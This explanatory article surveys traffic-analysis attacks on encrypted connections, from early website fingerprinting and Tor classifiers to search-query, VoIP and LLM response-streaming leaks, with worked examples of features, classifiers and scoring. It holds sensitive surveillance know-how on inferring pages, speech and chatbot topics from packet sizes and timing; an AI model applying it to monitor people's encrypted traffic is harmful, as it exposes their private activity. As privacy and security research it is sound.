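# Traffic classifiers on encrypted web, voice and LLM streams: what earlier attacks did and what carries over

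## What does encryption leave visible to an observer?

Traffic analysis is the study of who exchanges data with whom, how much and when, and it works without breaking encryption. Since around 2000, researchers have trained classifiers (programs that learn from examples to sort new cases into categories) on the patterns of encrypted connections to identify the websites people visit, the phrases they speak in internet calls and the commands they give to voice assistants. Since 2024, they have applied the same idea to the responses of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. All of this work exploits a side channel, which is information leaked through a system's observable behaviour, in this case the size and timing of packets.

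### What TLS hides and what it does not

Most web traffic, including traffic to chatbots, travels under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. At the start of a connection, the browser and the server agree on secret keys. The sender then cuts the data into records of at most 16,384 bytes, encrypts each one separately and puts a short unencrypted header in front of it. Someone without the keys cannot read the content or change it unnoticed. But Rescorla (2026) notes in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current text of the standard, that "TLS does not hide the length of the data it transmits".

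The length is in fact a readable number in the header of every record. It is the sum of the content, any padding (meaningless bytes that the sender may add to disguise the size), one byte for the type of content, and whatever the cipher adds. If the sender uses no padding, everything except the content is normally constant. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, a study of LLM traffic, write the relation as

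size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where the plaintext is the data before encryption, the ciphertext is the data after it, and C is a fixed overhead. Suppose a server sends the word "yes", which takes 3 bytes, under a common cipher that adds a 16-byte tag for detecting tampering. The header gives a length of 3 + 1 + 16 = 20 bytes. For "absolutely", which takes 10 bytes, it gives 27. An observer who knows that C is 17 subtracts it and learns that one message was seven bytes longer than the other, though not what either of them said. If the server had added seven bytes of padding to "yes", both records would have had a length of 27.

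The relation has two exceptions. Some older ciphers work in blocks of, say, 16 bytes and round the size up, which obscures small differences. Microsoft, where McDonald and Bar Or work, adds that if the server compresses the data before encrypting it, the observer sees the compressed size. Neither exception is a defence. The TLS standard leaves the real defence, padding, to applications. It allows a sender to pad any record but sets no policy on when or how much. Rescorla also acknowledges that traffic analysis works against TLS, and that it is particularly easy when there are few possible messages, as with a video service that has a fixed catalogue.

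The two ends of the connection are also visible, because the network needs addresses to deliver packets. In ordinary TLS 1.3, the browser's opening message also contains the site's name in plain text. In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues specify an extension that encrypts this name, but they point out that the server's numerical address, or an unencrypted lookup of that address by site name, can still reveal the site. Upturn similarly pointed out in an older report, *What ISPs Can See*, that internet service providers (ISPs) still see which domains a subscriber visits when browsing is encrypted.

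An observer can often tell from the address alone that someone is using a particular chatbot or reading a particular newspaper. Classifiers are used to infer what the address does not reveal, such as the page within the site or the subject of the conversation. They matter most for users of Tor, because Tor also hides which site the user is visiting. Tor is an anonymity network that passes traffic through three volunteer-run relays so that no single relay can identify both the user and the destination.

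### Who can be the observer

A passive observer is someone on the network path who records encrypted traffic without altering or decrypting it. Microsoft lists as possible observers a state actor at the internet provider level, someone on the local network and someone connected to the same Wi-Fi router. An internet provider sees traffic from the same households for years, while the operator of a café's Wi-Fi sees traffic from a few dozen customers for an hour.

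Internet providers can record customer activity at scale. *A Look At What ISPs Know About You* (2021), a US Federal Trade Commission staff study of six large American providers, describes them as gateways that can monitor and record what their customers do online. Two of the six said they used web browsing information to target advertisements. This is evidence that providers have the opportunity to monitor customers and a commercial interest in doing so, but the study did not examine fingerprinting of encrypted traffic.

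Some states go further. *Exporting the Great Firewall*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, cites leaked documents from the Chinese company Geedge Networks that describe a gateway product. The product applies machine learning to encrypted traffic to recognise virtual private networks and other censorship-evasion tools, and the operator can then block the suspect sessions. Recognising a type of software is easier than recognising a topic of conversation, but the equipment is already at the point in the network where a topic classifier would have to be.

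On Tor, the first of the three relays, called the guard, can also observe traffic. It knows the user's address and handles all the traffic on its route. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) studies an attacker who runs a guard. This attacker can separate pages that a user loads at the same time, because Tor normally gives each site its own labelled route, whereas an internet provider sees their traffic mixed together.

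### Tokens and streaming

An LLM writes its response one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so a long response takes a while to complete. Most chatbots therefore stream the response, sending the text one token or a small group of tokens at a time as the model generates it. A streamed response crosses the network as a series of encrypted messages whose sizes and times depend on the text and on the speed of generation. The form of these messages varies between services and has a large effect on what leaks.

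### From a recording to a guess

The raw material of every attack is a trace, the recorded sequence of packets for one page load, call or LLM response. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, write it as a list of triples (t, s, d): the time of each packet counted from the start, its size and its direction. The start of a trace for a chatbot's reply might look like this, with invented numbers:

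| Time | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 600 bytes | user to server |
| 240 ms | 95 bytes | server to user |
| 262 ms | 97 bytes | server to user |
| 285 ms | 101 bytes | server to user |

A feature is a number computed from a trace. Here the total received is 293 bytes, and the average gap between incoming packets is 22.5 milliseconds. The last three packets form a 45-millisecond burst, which is a run of packets in the same direction.

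The attack is much the same against a website, a phone call or a chatbot. The attacker first uses the service as an ordinary user would, visiting the pages or asking the questions of interest, and records the traffic. Because the attacker knows what produced each trace, they can label it correctly. McDonald and Bar Or sent each LLM 100 wordings of a question about the legality of money laundering, 100 times each, and added up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Pouryousef and colleagues collected 60,000 labelled interactions by sending 60 prompts to each of ten models in 100 separate sessions.

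The attacker then chooses what data to give the classifier. Pouryousef and colleagues computed 176 statistics for each trace, dropped eight that never varied, and used the rest to train a random forest, a method that combines the outputs of many decision trees. McDonald and Bar Or instead used the sequences of record sizes and times between arrivals to train a different tree-based method and two neural networks. In both cases, training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the known labels as well as possible. The attacker can then record a stranger's traffic, process it in the same way and take the classifier's output as a guess, without needing the stranger's keys.

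Researchers estimate how good such guesses are by testing the classifier on labelled traces that were kept out of its training. McDonald and Bar Or kept 20 of their 100 wordings out of training, so that the classifier could not score well by recognising a sentence it had already seen. Most tests also give the attacker traces already cut to a single interaction or page load. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the attacker can tell where each interaction begins and ends. Website fingerprinting identifies the site or page behind an encrypted trace by comparing it with labelled traces. *TSA-WF* (2025), a study of this attack, distinguishes a single-tab setting, in which the attacker knows when each page starts and stops loading, from a multi-tab setting, in which several pages overlap.

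### Closed and open worlds

In a closed-world test, every trace belongs to one of the classes the researchers trained the classifier on. If they trained it on 100 websites, the user in the test visits only those 100, and the classifier only has to pick the right one. *TSA-WF* treats this as the attacker's best case. A closed-world test works well enough for some questions, such as which of ten known models produced a response, but it is a poor fit for web surveillance because people visit millions of sites that no attacker has recorded.

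An open-world test adds that background, so most of its traces belong to none of the classes the attacker is looking for, and the classifier has to reject them. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025) describes the change as adding one class, "other", so that a problem with N monitored websites has N + 1 classes. With a single target, such as one sensitive topic, the classifier makes only a yes-or-no decision.

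### How to read the scores

One invented example can define the measures these studies report. A classifier examines 1,000 traces, 100 of which concern the target topic, and flags those it assigns to that topic.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target traces | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other traces | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of observed traces that belong to the target, 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of target traces that the classifier flags, 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged traces that belong to the target, 90 out of 120, or 75%. For the person under surveillance, precision is the chance that a flag is correct. The false-positive rate is the share of other traces that the classifier wrongly flags, 30 out of 900, or 3.3%. Even with a rate this low, wrong flags can far outnumber correct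 ones when the target is much rarer than in this example.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 96% here, but a program that never flagged anything would still score 90%. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 cases. When the share of positive cases (those in the target class) drops from half to a quarter, accuracy stays at 60% but precision falls from 60% to 33%. Some LLM studies instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class. In the table, recall is 90% for target traces and 96.7% for the others, so balanced accuracy is 93.3%. Another common score, F1, combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is 82% for the target class.

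These figures all depend on the threshold the attacker chooses. A classifier usually outputs a score for each trace, and the attacker flags the traces that score above the threshold. A stricter threshold might flag only 50 traces, 49 of them correctly, which raises precision to 98% but lowers recall to 49%. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it (AUPRC) is 100% for a perfect classifier.

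A random classifier's AUPRC is P / (P + N), the number of positives divided by the number of all cases (Saito and Rehmsmeier). With 100 targets among the 1,000 traces, a classifier that flags 200 traces at random will catch about 20 targets, and one that flags 500 will catch about 50. Precision stays near 10% at any threshold, so the area is also 10%. It would be 50% only if the two classes were equally large, and about 9% if there were ten negatives for each positive.

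For their LLM results, McDonald and Bar Or give 50% as the score of random classification, which is correct only if targets made up half of their test traces. They do not report that share. In a full collection for one model, targets made up 10,000 of 21,716 traces, or 46%, so 50% may be close to the true baseline, but it would not apply to a test with a different share of targets.

Precision depends on the mix of target and other traces, so a precision figure means little without the base rate. *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018) builds the base rate into its measure, r-precision, which is the precision a classifier would reach with r other traces for every target trace. The table above has r = 9. Shadbeh and colleagues use r = 10, a base rate of about 9%, and report a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922 for their best attack on Tor. With 1,000 visits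 to the monitored pages and 10,000 other visits, that would mean roughly 922 correct flags and 42 wrong ones.

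## How did classifiers come to recognise websites in encrypted traffic?

Before anyone built such classifiers, David Wagner and Bruce Schneier pointed out in 1996 that traffic analysis could reveal something about the contents of connections encrypted with SSL, the predecessor of TLS. Two years later, other researchers used the technique to work out which page a user had fetched from a known server. Panchenko, Niessen and colleagues credit the term "website fingerprinting" to Andrew Hintz in *Website Fingerprinting in Onion Routing Based Anonymization Networks* (2011). In 2002, Hintz attacked a proxy, an intermediary that hides the address of the website, and told five sites apart with success rates between 45% and 75%.

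### Matching the sizes of objects

A web page consists of a main document and objects, such as images, which the browser fetches separately. Around 2000, an observer could usually tell where one object ended and the next began, and so could list their approximate sizes. Sun, Simon and colleagues used that list as a page's fingerprint in *Statistical Identification of Encrypted Web Browsing Traffic* (2002). Most of the group are also inventors on a Microsoft patent application, *System and method for evaluating and enhancing source anonymity for encrypted web traffic* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2005), which describes a study of this kind in detail.

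The attacker visits each target page in advance and stores the sizes of its objects. When an unknown page crosses the network, the attacker compares its list Y with each stored list X using Jaccard's coefficient:

S(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

The numerator is the number of sizes that appear in both lists, and the denominator is the number that appear in either. Suppose a page has ten objects and one advertisement has changed since the attacker's visit. The lists then share nine of eleven sizes, which gives a score of 0.82. If two advertisements have changed, the lists share eight of twelve sizes and the score is 0.67.

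The study used a threshold of 0.7, so it would have missed the page with two new advertisements. The researchers collected just under 100,000 pages and tried to recognise just over 2,000 of them, all with medical information. They identified about 75% of the targets, or roughly 1,500 pages, and wrongly matched fewer than 1.5% of the other 98,000, or at most 1,470 pages. If a user visited every page once, up to half the matches could be wrong.

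Most of these errors came from a minority of generic-looking targets, such as error messages, according to the patent application. More than 77% of the target pages caused no false match at all, so an attacker could drop the rest and make few mistakes. Changing content was harder to avoid, as about 14% of pages scored below 0.7 against themselves even when the researchers refetched them immediately.

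The method stopped working when objects became hard to separate. Newer versions of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, sent many objects over one connection, and encrypted tunnels mixed all of a page's objects into a single stream. An observer of such a stream has to find a fingerprint in its packets.

### Counting packets of each length

In 2005, George Bissias and two colleagues compared the packet sizes and arrival times of 100 pages and recognised about 20% of them. Liberatore and Levine did much better in *Inferring the Source of Encrypted HTTP Connections* (2006), although they ignored timing and order and counted only how many packets of each length travelled in each direction.

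They loaded the 2,000 sites most visited from their university department every six hours for two months, through an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection to a single proxy. They then tried two classifiers. One was Jaccard's coefficient again, applied to the set of packet lengths that occurred. The other was naive Bayes, which estimates from the training traces how likely each count is for each site, and multiplies the results:

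p(C | A) ∝ p(C) × p(A₁ | C) × p(A₂ | C) × … × p(Aₙ | C)

Here C is a site, and A₁ to Aₙ are the counts observed in the unknown trace. If visits to a site nearly always contain two incoming packets of 468 bytes, a trace with two such packets raises that site's score and a trace with none lowers it. The method is called "naive" because it wrongly treats the counts as independent of each other.

With 1,000 sites and four training visits to each, Jaccard's coefficient picked the right site 72.1% of the time and naive Bayes 68.0%. The correct site was among the top ten guesses in almost 90% of cases. Liberatore and Levine also suggested why such a crude fingerprint worked. A trace contained about 37 different combinations of length and direction on average. If those were independent, they would carry about 130 bits of information, while singling out one site among 1,000 takes only 10. The real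 figure must be lower, because some sites were indistinguishable, but the estimate leaves a large margin.

An attacker could store a user's encrypted traffic first and build the library of fingerprints later. When the researchers recorded the training visits after the test visits, accuracy fell by less than 3% in relative terms.

Their claim about scale is weaker. They found that accuracy fell in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of sites N. For Jaccard's coefficient, the fit was

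accuracy = 1.068 − 0.034 × log₂ N

so each doubling of the number of sites cost about 3.4 percentage points. They took this as a sign that the attack would scale to the whole internet, which then had about 38 million active sites, and calculated that fingerprints of all their front pages would fit in 13 gigabytes. But putting 38 million into the formula gives an accuracy of about 21%, and the formula itself comes from tests with at most 2,000 sites.

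In 2009, Herrmann, Federrath and Wendolsky, in *Website Fingerprinting*, borrowed a better classifier from spam filtering. Multinomial naive Bayes treats a trace as a spam filter treats an email: packet lengths take the place of words, and what matters is how often each one occurs. One of their examples is a visit to Yahoo with the packets

−160, 1500, 468, −52, 1500, 1500, −52, 1500

where a minus sign marks a packet from the user. The classifier receives the counts: one packet of −160 bytes, two of −52, one of 468 and four of 1500. The researchers also took logarithms of the counts, so that a few very common lengths would not drown out the rest, and scaled each trace to the same overall size.

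Herrmann and colleagues tested the method on 775 popular sites and six privacy systems. On the four systems that pass traffic through one intermediary, including SSH and commercial virtual private networks, accuracy was between 94.9% and 97.6%. Part of the improvement over 2006 came from the choice of sites. The older classifiers also scored higher on the new recordings than they had in the earlier studies, and the researchers warned that results from different samples are not comparable.

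The attack largely failed on the other two systems, which use several relays. It recognised 20% of visits through JonDonym (also called JAP) and 3% through Tor. Random guessing among the 775 sites would be right 0.13% of the time, so Tor still leaked some information. Even so, researchers regarded Tor as safe from fingerprinting for two years.

### What Tor's fixed-size cells changed

Tor splits its traffic into cells of 512 bytes, padding the last one if necessary. According to Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor*, Tor then puts one or more cells into a TLS record, and the network splits the records into packets of at most about 1,460 bytes. A packet's length therefore depends mostly on how the cells happened to be grouped, so an observer learns little about the page by counting packet lengths.

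Cells do not hide how much data travels in each direction, or in what order. A page might have two images, one of 20,000 bytes and one of 30,000. Without Tor, the last packet of each image has a characteristic length. Tor hides that length, but an observer still sees a request go out, about 40 cells come back, another request go out and about 59 cells come back. The length of each burst gives the size of the image to within one cell. If another page loads the same images in the opposite order, the totals are the same but the 59-cell burst comes first. A classifier can tell these pages apart by the order of the bursts, but not by packet counts alone.

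Real traces are less orderly because browsers request several objects at once, so their cells overlap. Tor also breaks up long bursts by sending control cells in the opposite direction to regulate the flow. It sends one for every 50 cells received on a stream and another for every 100 on a route. The pattern is still regular enough to learn because a browser must fetch the main document before it can request the objects named in it.

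Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage*, measured this shift on Tor traffic from 95 websites. Their measure is mutual information, the number of bits that an observation Y reveals about the website X, and they split it by type of feature:

I(X; Y) = I(X; size) + I(X; direction | size) + I(X; timing | size, direction)

The second term is what direction adds once the observer knows the sizes, and the third is what timing adds to both. The size term was close to zero, and direction contributed the most, at 0.637 bits. That figure comes from a few summary statistics and is far below the information in a full trace. Identifying one of 95 equally likely sites takes 6.6 bits, and a classifier that is right 98% of the time, as later ones were, must extract more than six bits. That direction outweighs size on Tor is more informative than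 the exact value.

Fixed-size cells only partly explain the 3% result. When Panchenko and colleagues repeated the experiment for their 2011 study, they found that 36.4% of the pages had not finished loading, because Tor was slow and the browser timed out after 90 seconds. The classifier had therefore been trained partly on incomplete pages. When they raised the limit to 600 seconds, the same spam-filter method recognised 7.08% of visits.

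### Describing the shape of a page load

The 2011 study replaced naive Bayes with a support vector machine, which treats each trace as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between points of different classes. If no flat boundary separates the classes well, a mathematical transformation called a kernel makes a curved one possible.

Panchenko and colleagues also gave the classifier features that describe the course of a page load. They first removed packets of 52 bytes, which only acknowledge receipt and occur on every site. Then they recorded the bursts by inserting a marker wherever the traffic changed direction, with the amount of data just sent rounded to a multiple of 600 bytes. The other features were the approximate size of the main document, the totals in each direction and the share of incoming packets.

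On the same 775 sites, with 18 visits for training and two for testing in each round, accuracy rose to 54.61%. The study is unusually clear about where the improvement came from:

| Change | Accuracy on Tor before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine instead of naive Bayes | 2.96% | 11.09% |
| Only fully loaded pages | 11.09% | 30.98% |
| Hand-made features | 30.98% | 47.36% |
| Redirects, duplicates and broken loads removed | 47.36% | 54.61% |

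The burst markers were the most useful of the features and added almost nine points by themselves. But more than half of the improvement, 27 of the 52 points, came from cleaner recordings (the second and fourth rows). A real attacker cannot clean up the victim's traffic in this way, so they would not get the full improvement.

The researchers also ran what they believed to be the first successful open-world attack. They monitored five pages, trained the classifier on one visit to each of 4,000 other pages, and tested it on 1,000 pages it had not seen. Recall was 73% and the false-positive rate 0.05% when the five monitored pages were very popular ones. When they were sexually explicit pages, which a censor might look for, recall fell to 56% and the false-positive rate rose to 0.89%.

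Researchers chose these features, and even the rounding steps, through much trial and error. Another approach treated the whole trace as a string of symbols and counted the edits needed to turn one trace into another. In 2012, Xiang Cai and colleagues used this kind of edit distance with a support vector machine and recognised more than 80% of visits to 100 pages, and more than 70% of visits to 800 pages. Both figures, like those for other early attacks, come from the history in *Website Fingerprinting at Internet Scale* (Panchenko, Lanze and colleagues, 2016).

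That 2016 paper introduced CUMUL, an attack that needs hardly any hand-made features. It adds up the packet sizes as the page loads, counting incoming packets as positive and outgoing packets as negative, and uses the shape of the resulting curve. For a trace with packets p₁ to p_N, the curve runs from (0, 0) through the points (aᵢ, cᵢ), where

aᵢ = aᵢ₋₁ + |pᵢ| and cᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ

The value a is all the data sent so far in either direction, and c is the incoming data minus the outgoing data. An invented trace of six packets gives the following:

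| Packet | Size p | Total data a | Running balance c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −500 | 500 | −500 |
| 2 | +1,500 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | +1,500 | 3,500 | 2,500 |
| 4 | −500 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | +1,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 6 | +1,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |

Traces differ in length, but a support vector machine needs the same number of features for each. CUMUL joins the points with straight lines and measures the height of the curve at evenly spaced values of a. Four readings, at a = 1,500, 3,000, 4,500 and 6,000, give heights of 500, 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000. The attack also uses four totals as features, which here are four incoming packets, two outgoing packets, 5,000 bytes in and 1,000 bytes out.

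Suppose another page produces the same six packets, but with both requests at the start: −500, −500, +1,500, +1,500, +1,000, +1,000. The packet counts of 2006 and 2009 and CUMUL's four totals would be the same for both pages. The readings from the curve would be −500, 1,000, 2,500 and 4,000, the first two of which differ from the first page's.

CUMUL takes 100 readings from the curve, which brings the total to 104 features. Because the curve contains no times, a slow connection does not distort it. Panchenko and colleagues report that CUMUL was more accurate than every earlier attack on a standard set of Tor recordings and needed far less computation. However, they found that no attack, including their own, scaled to realistic browsing.

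### Comparing a trace with its nearest neighbours

The attack that CUMUL had to beat worked in almost the opposite way. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Attacks and Provable Defenses for Website Fingerprinting*, computed almost 4,000 features for each trace, among them the lengths of bursts and the concentration of outgoing packets. They classified an unknown trace by looking for the k training traces closest to it, a method called k-nearest neighbours. The distance between two traces is a weighted sum of the differences between their features:

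d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + … + wₙ|xₙ − yₙ|

The weights w start at random values, and the program adjusts them over several thousand rounds so that features that separate sites count for more. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know in advance which features matter. On Tor, for example, the number of different packet lengths is nearly useless, so its weight can shrink. The method recognised more than 90% of visits in a closed world of 100 pages taken from lists of sites blocked in China, Britain and Saudi Arabia.

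Jamie Hayes and George Danezis combined nearest-neighbour matching with a random forest in *k-fingerprinting* (2016). Each decision tree in the forest applies a series of tests to a trace, such as whether it has more than a certain number of incoming packets, until the trace reaches one of the tree's endpoints, called leaves. The list of leaves, one per tree, is the trace's fingerprint. Two traces are close if many trees put them in the same leaf. The attack labels a trace as a monitored page only if all of its k nearest neighbours belong to that page, so a larger k means fewer false alarms but more misses.

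Hayes and Danezis tried this on 30 hidden services, which are websites reachable only through Tor, against a background of 100,000 other pages. Recall was 85% and the false-positive rate was 0.02%. They also ranked their features and found that simple ones, such as the number of incoming packets, were more useful than elaborate ones. The classifier recognised some pages almost always and others hardly ever, so average results are a poor guide to the risk for visitors to any particular site.

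### Letting a network find the features

In all of these attacks, people chose which features of the traffic to measure. In 2018, two groups instead used deep neural networks, which learn their own features in successive layers. The input was the direction of each cell, +1 for outgoing and −1 for incoming, without sizes or times.

A convolutional network, the type that worked best, slides short filters along this sequence. A filter might have the values (+1, −1, −1, −1). At each position, the network multiplies each value by the direction beneath it and adds the four results. The sum is 4 where one outgoing cell is followed by three incoming ones, but only 2 in the middle of a long download, so this filter responds most strongly to the start of a reply. Training adjusts the filter values until the network tells the sites apart. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones and can respond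 to patterns such as a short reply followed by two long ones.

Vera Rimmer and colleagues recorded 2,500 visits to each of 900 sites over Tor for *Automated Website Fingerprinting through Deep Learning* (2018). Their networks recognised more than 96% of visits in a closed world of 100 sites and 94% with all 900. Payap Sirinam and colleagues designed a deeper convolutional network for *Deep Fingerprinting* (2018) and reached 98.3% accuracy on 95 sites.

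Set beside the earlier closed-world results, these numbers show a clear rise, but also a change in what the attacker has to collect:

| Attack | Connection | Sites | Visits per site, training and test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberatore and Levine, 2006 | SSH | 1,000 | 8 | 72.1% |
| Herrmann and colleagues, 2009 | SSH | 775 | 8 | about 94% |
| Panchenko and colleagues, 2011 | Tor | 775 | 20 | 54.6% |
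| Wang and colleagues, 2014 | Tor | 100 | 90 | over 90% |
| Rimmer and colleagues, 2018 | Tor | 900 | 2,500 | 94% |
| Sirinam and colleagues, 2018 | Tor | 95 | 1,000 | 98.3% |

The rows differ in sites, connections and amounts of data, so the differences in scores don't come only from the classifiers. Sirinam and colleagues made a fairer comparison on their own recordings, where CUMUL scored 97.3% and k-fingerprinting 95.5%. On undefended traffic, the best learned features beat CUMUL's 104-number curve by only one percentage point. The 2018 networks had a larger advantage against some defences. They also removed the need for an expert to invent new features whenever the traffic changed, but they needed hundreds of recordings of every site.

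Since then, accuracy in closed-world tests with about 100 sites and clean recordings has had little room to improve. Yu, Cui and colleagues say in *Mitigating Proxy-Induced Traffic Drift in Website Fingerprinting via Model-Agnostic Traffic Tailoring* (2026) that many deep-learning attacks exceed 95%, and Liu and colleagues cite a range of 91% to 98%. Both ranges include the 2018 result.

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 target harder conditions. *PrismWF* (2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to examine pieces of a trace at several scales. *SCSM* (2026) is a foundation model for traffic, meant to transfer from one setting to another without being retrained from scratch. Existing models are weak at this kind of transfer. Yu and colleagues found that they do poorly when users switch to a proxy protocol missing from the training data. The open-world results of Shadbeh and colleagues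 on Tor better indicate the current state of the field than any closed-world score.

### Leaks from pages that respond as the user types

Website fingerprinting treats a page load as a single event. Many web applications instead exchange a small message with the server after every click or keystroke, which makes them the most similar of the older targets to a chatbot. Shuo Chen and colleagues, in *Side-Channel Leaks in Web Applications* (2010), examined well-known applications for health records, tax returns, investments and web search. From the sizes of encrypted messages alone, they could infer a user's illnesses and medicines, family income and investment choices. They could also recover search queries from an encrypted office Wi-Fi network without joining it.

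"Side-Channel Leaks in Web Applications" attributes the leaks to three ordinary properties of these applications. Each step offers few choices, the replies to different choices differ in size, and each step depends on the one before. Together, these properties reveal much more than any one of them alone. Suppose a user types a four-letter word into a search box that fetches new suggestions after every letter. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible strings, far too many for an observer to tell apart by the size of a single message sent at the end. But the observer sees four replies, and each has at most 26 possible causes once the earlier letters are known. If every reply narrows the letter down to two candidates, only 2⁴ = 16 strings remain, and most of those will not be words.

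As in website fingerprinting, an attacker can go through the application in advance and record the size of each reply, but the attacker does not need to record every complete session. A table of single steps is enough to follow a user along a path that nobody has taken before. This also makes the leak hard to fix at the network level, because the developer has to know which steps reveal something sensitive. Chen and colleagues concluded that the problem affected the whole industry and that each application would need its own analysis.

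Replies are not the only source. John Monaco, in *What Are You Searching For?* (2019), recovered search queries from the requests that a browser sends while the user types. The attack combines three weak clues. Two of them come from the size of the request, which contains the query typed so far. HTTP/2, a newer version of the web protocol, compresses this text with a fixed code that gives common characters fewer bits. The letters c, a and t take five bits each, while u and p take six. Messages have a whole number of bytes, so, leaving aside the rest of the request, the compressed text grows like this:

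| Typed so far | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| c | 5 | 1 |
| ca | 10 | 2 |
| cat | 15 | 2 |
| cu | 11 | 2 |
| cup | 17 | 3 |

The third letter of "cup" adds a byte and the third letter of "cat" adds none, so an observer can rule out one of the two words. Spaces are easier to spot because the browser writes each one in a web address as the three characters %20, which add two bytes, more than any single letter can. An observer can therefore tell where one word ends and the next begins.

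The third clue is typing rhythm. The browser sends a request soon after each keystroke, so the gaps between packets approximate the gaps between keystrokes, which depend partly on which keys the fingers have to reach. Monaco's program used all three clues to assemble candidate queries from a dictionary of more than 12,000 words, and used a model of English to favour word sequences that people write.

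The list of 50 candidates included the correct query for up to 15% of searches. That is far below the accuracies for websites, but the task is much harder because the program had no recording of the query to compare with, and a dictionary of 12,000 words allows about 1.7 trillion three-word queries. An observer trying to learn exactly what one person searched for would usually fail, but an observer watching many people would recover some of their queries almost word for word, without knowing for certain which of the 50 candidates was right.

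## How did packet sizes give away speech in encrypted calls and voice commands?

Internet phone calls split speech into even smaller pieces than a search box splits a query, usually sending fifty packets a second. Between 2007 and 2011, Charles Wright, Fabian Monrose and their colleagues used packet sizes to infer the language of encrypted calls, then to find phrases in them, and finally to attempt transcripts. Other researchers later studied smart speakers, whose traffic reveals information more through the pattern of a whole exchange than through single sounds.

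### Why a vowel takes more bytes than an "f"

Programs for internet calls (voice over IP, or VoIP) compress speech with a codec. The codec typically compresses each 20 milliseconds of sound into a frame, which the program sends in its own packet. Speex, a free codec that Google Talk and other programs used, compresses sound using codebooks, which are numbered lists of short sound patterns. It finds the pattern that best reproduces the sound and puts that pattern's number in the frame, along with a few values for adjusting the pattern. A longer codebook offers better matches but needs more bits for each number.

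A variable-bit-rate codec uses more bits for sounds that are hard to reproduce and fewer for easy ones, which saves bandwidth with little loss of quality. In variable-bit-rate mode, Speex uses more bits for vowels than for fricatives, hissing sounds such as "f" and "s". Silence needs the fewest bits, and each person in a two-way call is silent about 63% of the time.

Encryption preserves these differences. The standard way to protect a call is the Secure Real-time Transport Protocol (SRTP), which by default uses a stream cipher. The cipher combines each frame with an equally long string of key bits, so the encrypted frame is exactly as long as the original. Rounded up to whole bytes, 20 milliseconds of speech takes 42 bytes at 16.6 kilobits per second and 86 bytes at 34.2 kilobits per second. An observer who sees the larger packet can guess that the caller was saying a vowel rather than an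 "f".

The pattern shows up in single words. *Spot me if you can* (Wright, Ballard and colleagues, 2008) encoded recordings of several people saying "artificial". The second to fifth packets, which contain the "a", were usually large, at 35.8 kilobits per second. The sizes dipped at packets 12 to 14 for the "f" and at packets 20 to 22 for the "sh". The "t" was encoded at 24.6 kilobits per second both in this word and in "intelligence".

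The size of a single packet is still ambiguous, because English has between 40 and 60 phonemes, the basic sounds that make up words, and the codec produced only 21 packet sizes. The attacks on calls therefore use sequences of packets.

### Which language are the callers speaking?

The first attack needed only rough statistics about a call. For *Language Identification of Encrypted VoIP Traffic* (2007), Wright, Ballard and colleagues used telephone recordings of 2,066 native speakers of 21 languages, at least about two minutes each. They played the recordings over a VoIP connection between two computers and noted the size of every packet. At telephone quality, the Speex codec produced nine different packet sizes.

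Languages differ in how often they use each sound and in which sounds follow one another. To capture both, the researchers counted every run of three consecutive packet sizes. If the packets have 55, 86, 60, 50 and 46 bytes, the runs are (55, 86, 60), (86, 60, 50) and (60, 50, 46). Some runs vary as much among speakers of one language as they do between languages, which makes them useless for telling languages apart. The researchers therefore calculated a ratio for each run g,

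DIS(g) = variation between languages / variation within languages

and kept only the runs with a ratio above 1. The classifier compared how often these runs occurred in a caller's speech with their average frequency in each language, and chose the closest language. For every speaker tested, the researchers built the averages from the other speakers only.

This version named the right language 16.3% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random guessing. It had too little data. Nine sizes allow 9³ = 729 different runs of three packets, of which 451 passed the test, and each speaker supplied only about 7,300 runs for estimating all those frequencies. The researchers improved the classifier by merging the nine sizes into three groups: the two smallest, which mostly encode silence, the largest, and everything in between. This left few enough combinations to count runs of four packets, of which 47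 were useful, and accuracy rose to 66%.

Accuracy varied widely by language. The improved classifier recognised 14 of the 21 languages more than 90% of the time, but its first guess was never right for Czech, Spanish or Vietnamese. It mistook speakers of these and some other languages for Hungarian speakers. When choosing between only two languages, it was right 86.6% of the time on average. It could hardly tell Czech from Japanese, with 54% accuracy, but made no mistakes between Brazilian Portuguese and Korean.

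The researchers tried several ways of grouping the sizes and kept the best, which may have inflated the 66% somewhat. But they repeated the first experiment with six languages over a home internet connection and found no significant loss of accuracy.

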